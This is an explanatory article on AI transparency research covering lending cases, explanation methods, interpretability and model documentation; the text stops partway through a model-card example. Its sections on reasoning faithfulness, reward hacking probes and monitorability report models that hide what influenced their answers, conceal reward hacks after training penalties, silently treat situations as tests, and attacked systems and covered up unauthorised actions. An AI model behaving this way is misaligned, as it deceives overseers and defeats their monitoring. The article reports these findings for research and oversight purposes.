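# Transparency research on AI systems: what it covers and how developers, regulators, civil society and affected communities can work on it together

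## What transparency research on AI covers and why some call it a priority

Transparency research on artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how to let others understand and check AI systems and the conduct of the people who build and use them. It covers small statistical models that score loan applications as well as the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists, auditors and campaigners work on it, and they often mean different things by "transparency".

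Much of the demand for transparency research comes from automated decisions about individual people. Kenya's 256 licensed digital lenders have paid out 8.37 million loans, and Kevin Mutiso points out in allAfrica's *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026) that they use models, not credit officers, to read the applications. In South Africa, the High Court struck down the automated vetting for a social grant that the government launched in 2020, and the government has appealed, as Mark Gaffley recounts in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

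### A refused loan

A US lending case shows who needs to know what about an AI system. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office that its lending models harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. According to the office, the models helped to decide who could borrow, on what terms and at what price. Applications went through three algorithmic stages, and "knockout rules" rejected some people early on, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). One input was a "Cohort Default Rate", which the lawyers Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) describe as an average rate of loan defaults tied to particular colleges. Two applicants with the same income and debts could therefore get different results if they had studied at different colleges. The state also alleged, as the National Law Review reported, that Earnest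 had not assessed its models for discriminatory effects and that its process for overriding them lacked proper oversight. Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on these allegations.

An applicant whom such a system turns down would want to know whether a knockout rule or a low score caused the rejection, which facts counted, whether those facts were right, and whom to ask for a review. *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024), the record of a Singapore meeting of officials, companies and academics, gives an invented example in which a bank rejects "Alice" without giving a reason. She cannot tell how to improve her next application, and she has no way to notice a bias that will keep affecting other people.

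Even a truthful explanation, such as "Your college's default rate counted against you," would account only for her own refusal. She could not tell from it whether the variable works against Black applicants as a group, because that pattern appears only across thousands of decisions.

The lender, especially if it bought the model from someone else, needs to know what data went into the model, how well it predicts for different kinds of borrower, and which uses to avoid. A regulator needs refusal rates by group, the tests the lender ran or skipped, and a record of when staff overruled the model. An outside researcher wants to check all this without relying on the lender's word. The researcher could submit invented applications that differ only in the college listed, or analyse a large set of real decisions with the names removed.

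A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as an estimated chance of default. Its weights are the numbers inside that function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data, which for a lender would be past loans and how they ended. A credit-scoring model may have a few dozen weights, while a large language model has billions or more. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, so an outside evaluator may examine a different checkpoint from the one the company releases. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time.

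The developer builds a model and the deployer uses it in a product or a decision, though one organisation can do both. Someone with black-box access, like the researcher with the invented applications, can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Someone with white-box access can also inspect the weights and the model's internal activity.

### Explanation, documentation and access

The needs of these four parties correspond to three strands of research: explanation, documentation and access. Laws can require any of the three. Explanation means working out why a model produced a given output or how it works inside. Documentation means keeping written records of a model's data, training, tests, limits and intended uses. The best-known format is the model card, a short standard record of one model. Access means enabling outsiders to examine a system themselves, either through an ordinary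 user account or from inside the company, as a few evaluators have begun to do.

Developers can document how a system was built without being able to explain its individual decisions, and vice versa. A developer could publish the full training data, the test results and every design decision behind a large neural network, and people might still be unable to tell why it gave a particular answer. A lender that uses a simple points table can tell an applicant exactly how their score was calculated, yet may have no record of which past borrowers the table was based on or whether anyone tested it on different groups.

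Access does not replace the other two. A researcher with only black-box access might detect the effect of the college variable without any explanation from the model or paperwork from the lender. But queries and weights will not show what the lender knew about that effect, or when, so someone has to read its records to find out.

### One word, several meanings

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) is the most influential attempt to clarify the technical vocabulary. Lipton found that researchers called their models "interpretable" without agreeing on what the word meant, and distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation. Post hoc explanation covers other information people can get from a model after it has produced its output, such as a sentence of justification or a similar past case. It may reveal little about how the model works.

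Lipton then split transparency into three notions:

- Simulatability: a person could take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output.
- Decomposability: each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure itself, and can for instance prove that it will settle on a single solution.

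In one of these senses, a linear model may be less transparent than a small neural network, contrary to the common assumption that simple kinds of model are transparent and neural networks are not. A linear model only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but with enough inputs nobody can hold it in mind. The individual weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Lipton also notes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, and that the process by which they decide may differ from the process by which they explain. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by the same three notions and still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

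Regulators who ask for transparency usually want facts about the company as well as the model. In a literature survey, *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) listed seven uses of the word. Some concern what a company does with personal data, and others concern whether another team could reproduce a result, whether people can understand a system's functions and limits, or whether it treats groups equally. They argue that because the word has so many meanings, policymakers make vague demands and engineers answer a different question from the one policymakers meant.

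Their remedy is to start from the person who receives the information. It should suit that person's level of understanding, relate to what the person has seen the system do, and be honest, which they take to mean true, as complete as necessary and free of any intent to deceive. Honesty matters because the parties want different things. Mei and colleagues list leading a user into some action among deployers' aims, while users want to judge whether the system deserves trust. The same explanation can serve the first aim and defeat the second, and developers and deployers choose which explanations to offer.

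Official statements tend to combine these meanings of transparency. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls on those who build and run AI systems to provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". They should foster a general understanding of what the systems can and cannot do, tell people when they are dealing with one, explain in plain terms what led to an output where feasible and useful, and give people harmed by a system enough information to challenge its output. The refused applicant would gain most from the last item. The accompanying rationale says that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. This limit is defensible in Alice's case, but it is much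 less helpful to a researcher who suspects that the fault lies in the data.

### What different groups say they lack

Until recently, researchers had little systematic evidence on how these needs differ for chatbots and other generative AI. Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 400 people in 27 countries between October 2025 and April 2026 for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026). The respondents were 250 end-users, 94 "builders" who develop AI or put it into products, and 56 people who make or advise on AI policy. They rated the importance of 13 features, from source citations to independent audits, and said whether the AI tool they used offered each one. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100, subtracted the percentage of "yes" answers among all yes-or-no answers, and called the difference a gap.

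| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance (0–100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average reported availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Average gap, in points | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Gap for a statement of the system's confidence | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

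(The gaps are those in the paper's main text; a note to one of its charts gives 35.6, 19.4 and 23.0.)

All three groups attach about the same importance to transparency, but they differ in how much of it they think they already have. Smith and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of power, since the people who design the features also benefit most from them. System cards, the longer safety and testing reports that come with major releases, fit that interpretation, because most end-users have never heard of them. But part of the difference may come from familiarity, since builders know where to look and the survey measured only what people believed was available. The sizes of the gaps should also be treated with caution, because the method subtracts a percentage from a rating and drops everyone who answered "don't know", which was 121 out of 400 people for independent audits.

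What users wanted also changed with the task. Smith and colleagues asked end-users to pick the three most useful features for different questions. For a trivial factual question, 12% chose a statement of what the system should not be used for, compared with 44% for a question about a persistent headache. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single standard will serve everyone, and they recommend involving underserved users in the design of new tools.

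Knowing that an output came from AI, which comes first in the OECD's rationale, was a priority for about a third of the policymakers but only 13–15% of the others. That may just reflect who answered. All the end-users surveyed had chosen to use an AI tool, and people who use a chatbot already know that it is one. The survey therefore provides little evidence about people affected by AI systems they don't use, such as loan applicants, who may not know that a model was involved.

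### The argument for priority

The case for treating transparency as a priority, rather than as one good thing among many, runs roughly as follows.

1. The other safeguards against harmful AI, namely liability, regulation, consumer choice and scientific checking, all need facts about how systems work and how organisations use them.
2. Developers and deployers hold most of those facts, and outsiders cannot recover many of them from a system's outputs.
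3. Companies often have reasons to keep the facts to themselves.
4. So the other safeguards will work badly until someone finds reliable ways to get the facts out and to check them.

The first two steps look strong. To sue, an injured person has to know whom to blame. Masaar's *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026) explains that this can be hard because the harm may come from a system's design, a client's use of it or a supplier's work, and the company controls the records that would show which. Regulators need decisions to analyse when they test for bias, buyers need a way to compare products to choose the safer one, and scientists need a developer's set-up to repeat its results.

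On the third step, Smith and colleagues list competitive advantage, intellectual property and exposure to lawsuits among the reasons for withholding information. They also cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much leading developers disclose and in which scores fell by an average of 17 points between 2024 and 2025. Chen sets out the opposing view that competition and concern for reputation could push companies to disclose about as much as their users want, without rules. This is plausible when the person who wants the information is the paying customer. It is much less plausible for someone a lender has already refused, and it hardly applies to someone applying for a government grant, who cannot go to another government instead.

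The fourth step is the weakest, because the other safeguards can need information even if information is not what they lack most. Massachusetts had a consumer protection law and an office willing to enforce it, and without those, better knowledge of Earnest's models might have changed nothing. Some safeguards also need less information than others. A ban on automated refusals, or a right to have a human decide the case afresh, would protect an applicant even if nothing were known about how the model worked.

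### Seeing and governing

The best-known objection to transparency is that information about a system may not give people control over it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) attributes most calls for transparency to the reasoning that observation yields insight, insight yields knowledge, and knowledge makes it possible to govern a system. The paper sets out ten limitations of the transparency ideal, several of which identify where this reasoning fails.

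Exposing an organisation's conduct changes it only if the organisation can be shamed or punished. The data broker industry, for example, has so far resisted calls for openness. An organisation can also disclose so much that the important information is hard to find. Public disclosure leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it, usually alone. Even full access does not guarantee understanding. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers who could see the whole system could not say precisely where the fault was.

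Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system, at the people, institutions and code that work together, instead of only inside the algorithm. The Earnest case lends their proposal some support, since part of the complaint concerned staff overriding the models, which inspecting the weights would not have uncovered.

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) similarly argue in *Transparent to whom?* that there is no accountability without a critical audience, meaning people able to question what they see. In South Africa, the think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants acted as that audience when they challenged the grant system in court.

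In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen argues that transparency can do harm. Building on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Nguyen holds that experts who must justify themselves to the public will hide their real reasons and invent others that outsiders can accept. A lender required to explain every loan refusal might do this. But the argument is about transparency to the public in matters that require expertise, so it applies less to access for specialist auditors, who can understand the real reasons.

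People who call transparency research a priority usually reply that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. Ananny and Crawford partly agree. They accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code, but they also call looking inside "sometimes unnecessary". They seem to be right about that. At Earnest, refusal rates by race would have been enough to show a disparity without any view of the model, but the lender holds those figures too. This supports a weaker version of the reply, that outsiders nearly always need something the company has. What they need depends on who is asking and what that person has the power to do about the answer.

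## Explaining what a model does and why

Researchers have four main ways to explain a model's output, such as a decision to refuse someone a loan. Feature attribution and counterfactual explanation compare the model's outputs for different inputs, so they work best on models that score people on a modest number of facts. The other two methods, which apply mostly to large language models, are reading the model's internal activity and reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Explanations from all four methods need to be checked for faithfulness, the degree to which they match what actually caused the output. People often find an explanation clear and convincing even when it matches the actual cause poorly.

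### Feature attribution

A feature is one fact in the input, such as an applicant's income. Feature attribution compares a trained model's output for one input with its output for a baseline input, and divides the difference among the features. The result is a list of numbers or, for an image, a heat map, which is of little use to a blind user.

Suppose a lender's model estimates a default risk of 0.10 at baseline, for someone with an ordinary income and a clean record. With low income alone the estimate is 0.20, with missed payments alone it is 0.25, and with both it is 0.45. An applicant with both therefore scores 0.35 above the baseline. Adding the two facts one at a time does not settle how much each contributes, because the answer depends on the order:

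| Order | Low income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Low income first | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Missed payments first | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated, and Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP. For feature i, the formula is

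φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of that set. The sum covers every such set. The term v(S) is the model's estimate when only the features in S take the applicant's values and the rest stay at the baseline. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is what feature i adds to S. With two features, each share is one half. Low income gets ½(0.20 − 0.10) + ½(0.45 − 0.25) = 0.15 and missed payments get ½(0.25 − 0.10) + ½(0.45 − 0.20) = 0.20, which sum to the rise of 0.35.

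Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions together: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares from two separate games add up when the games are combined. This is a large part of the method's appeal. But the applicant may not want what the conditions guarantee. In the example, 0.10 of the rise appears only when both facts are present, and the formula splits that part evenly. An applicant who reads "low income: 0.15" might expect a better income to cut the estimate by 0.15, but the cut would be 0.20.

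The shares also depend on the baseline. If the lender compares the same applicant with a low-income customer who has never missed a payment, low income gets a share of zero and missed payments get 0.25. Both sets of numbers are correct for their own baselines, and the lender usually chooses which baseline to use.

A real model with twenty features has more than a million possible sets of them, so software either estimates the values by sampling or uses the model's structure to shorten the calculation. The software also needs a replacement value for each "absent" feature. If the replacements are drawn at random from other customers, the model may be tested on people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. If they are typical of similar customers, a feature the model never uses can receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. The choice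 of replacement could therefore determine what a regulator finds when looking for the influence of race or sex.

Attributions can misrepresent how a model works. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, and some popular methods still produced much the same heat maps. Slack and colleagues (2020) built deliberately biased classifiers for which SHAP and another leading method gave innocuous-looking explanations. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for reasonably flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves when a feature changes. This is a worst-case result and may not hold for a given lender's model. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and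 then querying the model about it directly, many times if necessary.

Even a perfectly faithful attribution explains only the model's score, which may itself be wrong. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a warning system that flags 80 out of 1,000 students as likely to fail a physics exam, when only 30 of those 80 do fail. The other 50 could each receive an accurate explanation of why the system flagged them, even though its prediction was wrong.

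### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. The method needs the model, the person's case and the outcome they wanted, and it produces one or more altered cases. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly as a way for companies to meet European demands for a right to an explanation without disclosing their models. They look for the altered case x′ that minimises

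λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real case, f is the model, y′ is the output the person wanted and d measures the distance between the two cases. The first term penalises altered cases that miss the wanted output, and the second penalises large changes. Increasing λ gives more weight to reaching the wanted output.

If the lender refuses loans above a risk of 0.30, the applicant at 0.45 could receive either of two explanations:

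- "If you had not missed payments, your estimated risk would have been 0.20 and we would have approved the loan."
- "If your income had not been low, your estimated risk would have been 0.25 and we would have approved the loan."

Neither fact alone would have led to a refusal, so changing either one is enough to get the loan. The attribution gave missed payments the larger share, but nobody could work out from 0.15 and 0.20 alone that either change would be enough. An explanation that lists such changes seems more useful to someone who wants to know what to do next. The outside researcher who submits many pairs of applications that differ only in the college is using the same logic.

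There are usually many counterfactuals to choose from. With two features there were already two, and a model with dozens may have hundreds. The choice depends on the distance measure d, which contains assumptions about which changes are small. Missed payments can stay on a credit record for years, while a person might find a better-paid job in months, or never. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) therefore limited the search to changes that the person could actually make. That helps with advice, but it can hide grounds for complaint. An Earnest applicant could not have gone back and attended another college, so the limited search would leave that change out, even though the applicant would have needed to know that a different college would have got them the loan to suspect unfairness.

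Changing one feature in real life also tends to change others. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job raises their income but resets their time in their current job, which the model may count against them (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020). To predict the net effect, the lender would need to know how the features affect one another, and a model that only predicts default does not contain that information.

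The model may also change before the applicant returns. Suppose the lender lowers its limit to 0.22 the following year. An applicant who cleared their payment record now scores 0.20 and gets the loan, but one who raised their income instead scores 0.25 and is refused again. Unless the lender promises to honour the explanation, it only describes the earlier decision, even though it reads like advice.

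### Whether explanations improve decisions

The usual argument for giving explanations to loan officers, doctors or judges is that they help people notice when a model is wrong. An early experiment was encouraging. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced the attribution method LIME in 2016, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed its predictions to 27 students with some training in machine learning, first without explanations and then with the influential parts of each picture highlighted. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

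Larger experiments mostly found less benefit from showing people how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model weighted each feature, and others saw only its estimate. Seeing a simple model's workings made people better at predicting its output but not at deciding when to follow it. It also made them worse at catching the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

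Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Wang and Yin (2021) compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting reoffending and identifying forest types. In the forest task, where few participants had any expertise, many of the explanations failed on every measure. Counterfactual explanations did not help people judge when to trust the model, even in the more familiar reoffending task.

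In a randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. The model's heat maps highlighted parts of the image that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which could have revealed the bias. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

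| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points that the biased model cost, a difference small enough to be chance.

Meta-analyses show similar results. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people did better with an AI recommendation and an explanation than with no AI, but no better than with the recommendation alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Providing explanations made no detectable difference.

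Chatbot explanations also seem to encourage over-reliance. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on both its correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) warn that flawed explanations can increase over-reliance and that people who know little about the subject may struggle to get anything from them.

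Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer a plausible account of when explanations do work. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI, and explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze from scratch. The husky experiment fits this account, because anyone can see snow once it is highlighted. But a list of Shapley values showing that missed payments contributed 0.20 does not help a loan officer check whether a borrower will repay.

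All of this concerns people who use a model's advice, such as loan officers. An applicant who is refused a loan has a different decision to make, such as whether to appeal. An explanation that doesn't help the loan officer could still help the applicant, if only by letting them spot that the lender had wrongly recorded a payment as missed.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Attributions and counterfactuals are hard to apply to a chatbot. Its input may run to thousands of words, its output is a long text, and much of what people want to know concerns the steps in between. Interpretability researchers try to study these steps. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each fragment of the text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which only someone with white-box access can record. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that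 correspond to recognisable concepts. Confusingly, they also call these patterns features. They also look for circuits, the chains through which features influence each other and finally the output.

Single neurons looked like the natural place to start, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons folds several unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers tried to unfold them by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each list of activations h as a weighted sum:

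h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction that may stand for one concept, and each f measures how active that concept is. Training pushes most f's to zero for any given word, so a person has only a few concepts to look at.

The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of interpretability papers from the AI company Anthropic, applies this method to a tiny one-layer model in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. In the larger model, the team found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at an artificially high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Interventions like this are the method's main check on faithfulness. A pattern may accompany a topic without affecting the output, but if changing the pattern changes the output in the expected way, the pattern probably helps produce it.

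By 2025 the team could trace some circuits from input to output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which shows that a model can give a plausible but wrong account of its own calculation.

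These methods are laborious and often fail. The Anthropic researchers said their circuit diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the diagrams covered only part of the mechanism. Two leading teams have since moved away from seeking a full account. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the Google DeepMind team would stop pursuing complete understanding and instead pick problems on which it could measure success with today's models. One reason was an Anthropic study in which adding a pattern to the activations had worked better than more complex methods.

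Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time.

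Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved more tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so a description has to carry information about the activations to score well. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they revealed traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. An auditor might use this method to find out whether a lending assistant had inferred an applicant's sex from a form that never mentioned it.

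Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the same method turned up cases in which the model internally represented a situation as a test without saying so in its output. The team had to confirm such findings with independent methods, because the training rewards reconstruction and does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. In principle, the two copies could develop wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a human reader, or a description could mix true details with invented ones.

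Other tools give narrower information. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "lens" that lists concepts a model represents partway through its processing, and a way to remove some of the noise from that list, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise one kind of internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect an internal signal of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. A probe needs so little computation that it can run on every output, but it detects only what researchers trained it to detect.

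Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to help monitor its products, but Lindsey's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. That seems right, because the method can produce a plausible sentence about almost any pattern of activity.

Some researchers doubt that full understanding is out of reach. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the most-studied image model. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time, and that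 people can describe them concisely and predict when they will fire. If these findings are confirmed, researchers could study networks directly instead of through a second model that only approximates them. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so replication by other groups would be valuable. Even if the findings are replicated, describing each neuron would not by itself explain why a model with millions of them gave a particular answer.

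### Reading the reasoning a model writes

Many language models now write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. Users can get this explanation in plain language by asking an ordinary question, without access to the model's weights. But some developers show users only a summary, and the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

Researchers usually test this by planting a hint:

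1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, since there the hint probably caused the answer.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions relying on the hint.

If the model switches its answer on 40 questions out of 100 and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, its faithfulness score is 25%. More rigorous versions of the test also adjust for switches that would have happened by chance.

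Turpin and colleagues used an early form of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one variant, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. Biases like this reduced accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias, and the others gave ordinary-sounding reasons for the wrong option.

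Models trained specifically to reason disclose what influenced their answers more often, but still not reliably. At Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Using a different set of hints, Chua and Evans (2025) found rates of 59% for R1 and 7% for a comparable DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The gap between R1's two scores suggests that faithfulness scores depend on the hints as well as the model, so a single figure for how honest a model's reasoning is would not mean much.

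Planted hints are also artificial. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to normal questions, such as saying yes both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, with an argument for each. They found such patterns in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that when a clue was so complicated that a model had to reason in order to use it, the written reasoning nearly always showed the model using it. A long calculation is harder to do without writing anything down than simply accepting an answer suggested by a professor.

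That defence depends on models still needing the written steps, and in 2026 they needed them less. According to Lindsey, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, finds that written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence.

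When several models work together, each model's reasoning covers only its own part of the job. Naik and colleagues interviewed 13 people who build such systems at a large technology company. One of them wanted logs that would let developers and users follow the agents' communication step by step.

Developers can also damage this kind of evidence through training. In October 2026 Google reported on a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs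 in the solutions are proportional to the number of hacks, the model was producing about four times as many unmentioned hacks at the end of training as at the start.

In a similar Google run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a frontier model, but OpenAI researchers had reported the same kind of result in 2025. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An outsider who reads a model's reasoning needs to know whether its developer followed the same rule. They would have to check the developer's training records, because reasoning that has lost its mentions of shortcuts looks much like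 reasoning from a model that took none.

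## Documenting models and data

Companies rarely share training records like Google's with outsiders, who usually have to rely on documentation the developer writes for them. The three main formats are datasheets, model cards and system cards.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed datasheets for datasets, modeled on those in the electronics industry, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet of operating limits and test results. The paper lists more than fifty questions about why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should use it for, and who maintains it. One question is whether the dataset is a sample of something larger and, if so, whether it is representative. A lender documenting its past loans would have to answer that the data covers only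 people who got a loan, so nobody knows how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, introduced model cards. A card has nine short sections, including intended uses, test data, training data, test results and ethical considerations. The format's main innovation was reporting test results by group, and by combinations of characteristics such as age and sex. The sample card for a smile detector showed that the detector's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

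System cards emerged with the large language models of the 2020s. They cover a model together with its safeguards and concentrate on what could go wrong. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed documentation for five leading models. Of these, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety testing, including attacks by several outside organisations and assessments of biological risk. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the whole system in the most detail, with sections on reward hacking, interpretability and the model's welfare. Google and xAI call their equivalent documents "model cards".

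| | Datasheet | Model card | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One dataset | One trained model | A major release, with its safeguards |
| Writers | The people who assemble the data | The model's developers | The developer's safety and testing staff |
| Stage | From before collection starts, with later updates | After training and testing | At release |
| Main readers | Developers choosing training data | Developers and deployers choosing a model | Researchers, officials, journalists and business customers |
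| Usual length | Several pages | One or two pages | Dozens to hundreds of pages |

The timing of documentation matters because some facts are hard to recover later. Someone who reads the datasheet questions before collecting data can still ask people for consent, or record which region they live in. Model cards also lose much of their value if developers publish them after people have started using the model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) recounts that Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

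### An empty entry and an informative one

Suppose a company sells a credit model to lenders and has to fill in the "test results" section of its model card. It could write either of these (invented) entries:

- "We tested the model extensively on a diverse population. It wrongly refuses only 8% of good borrowers."
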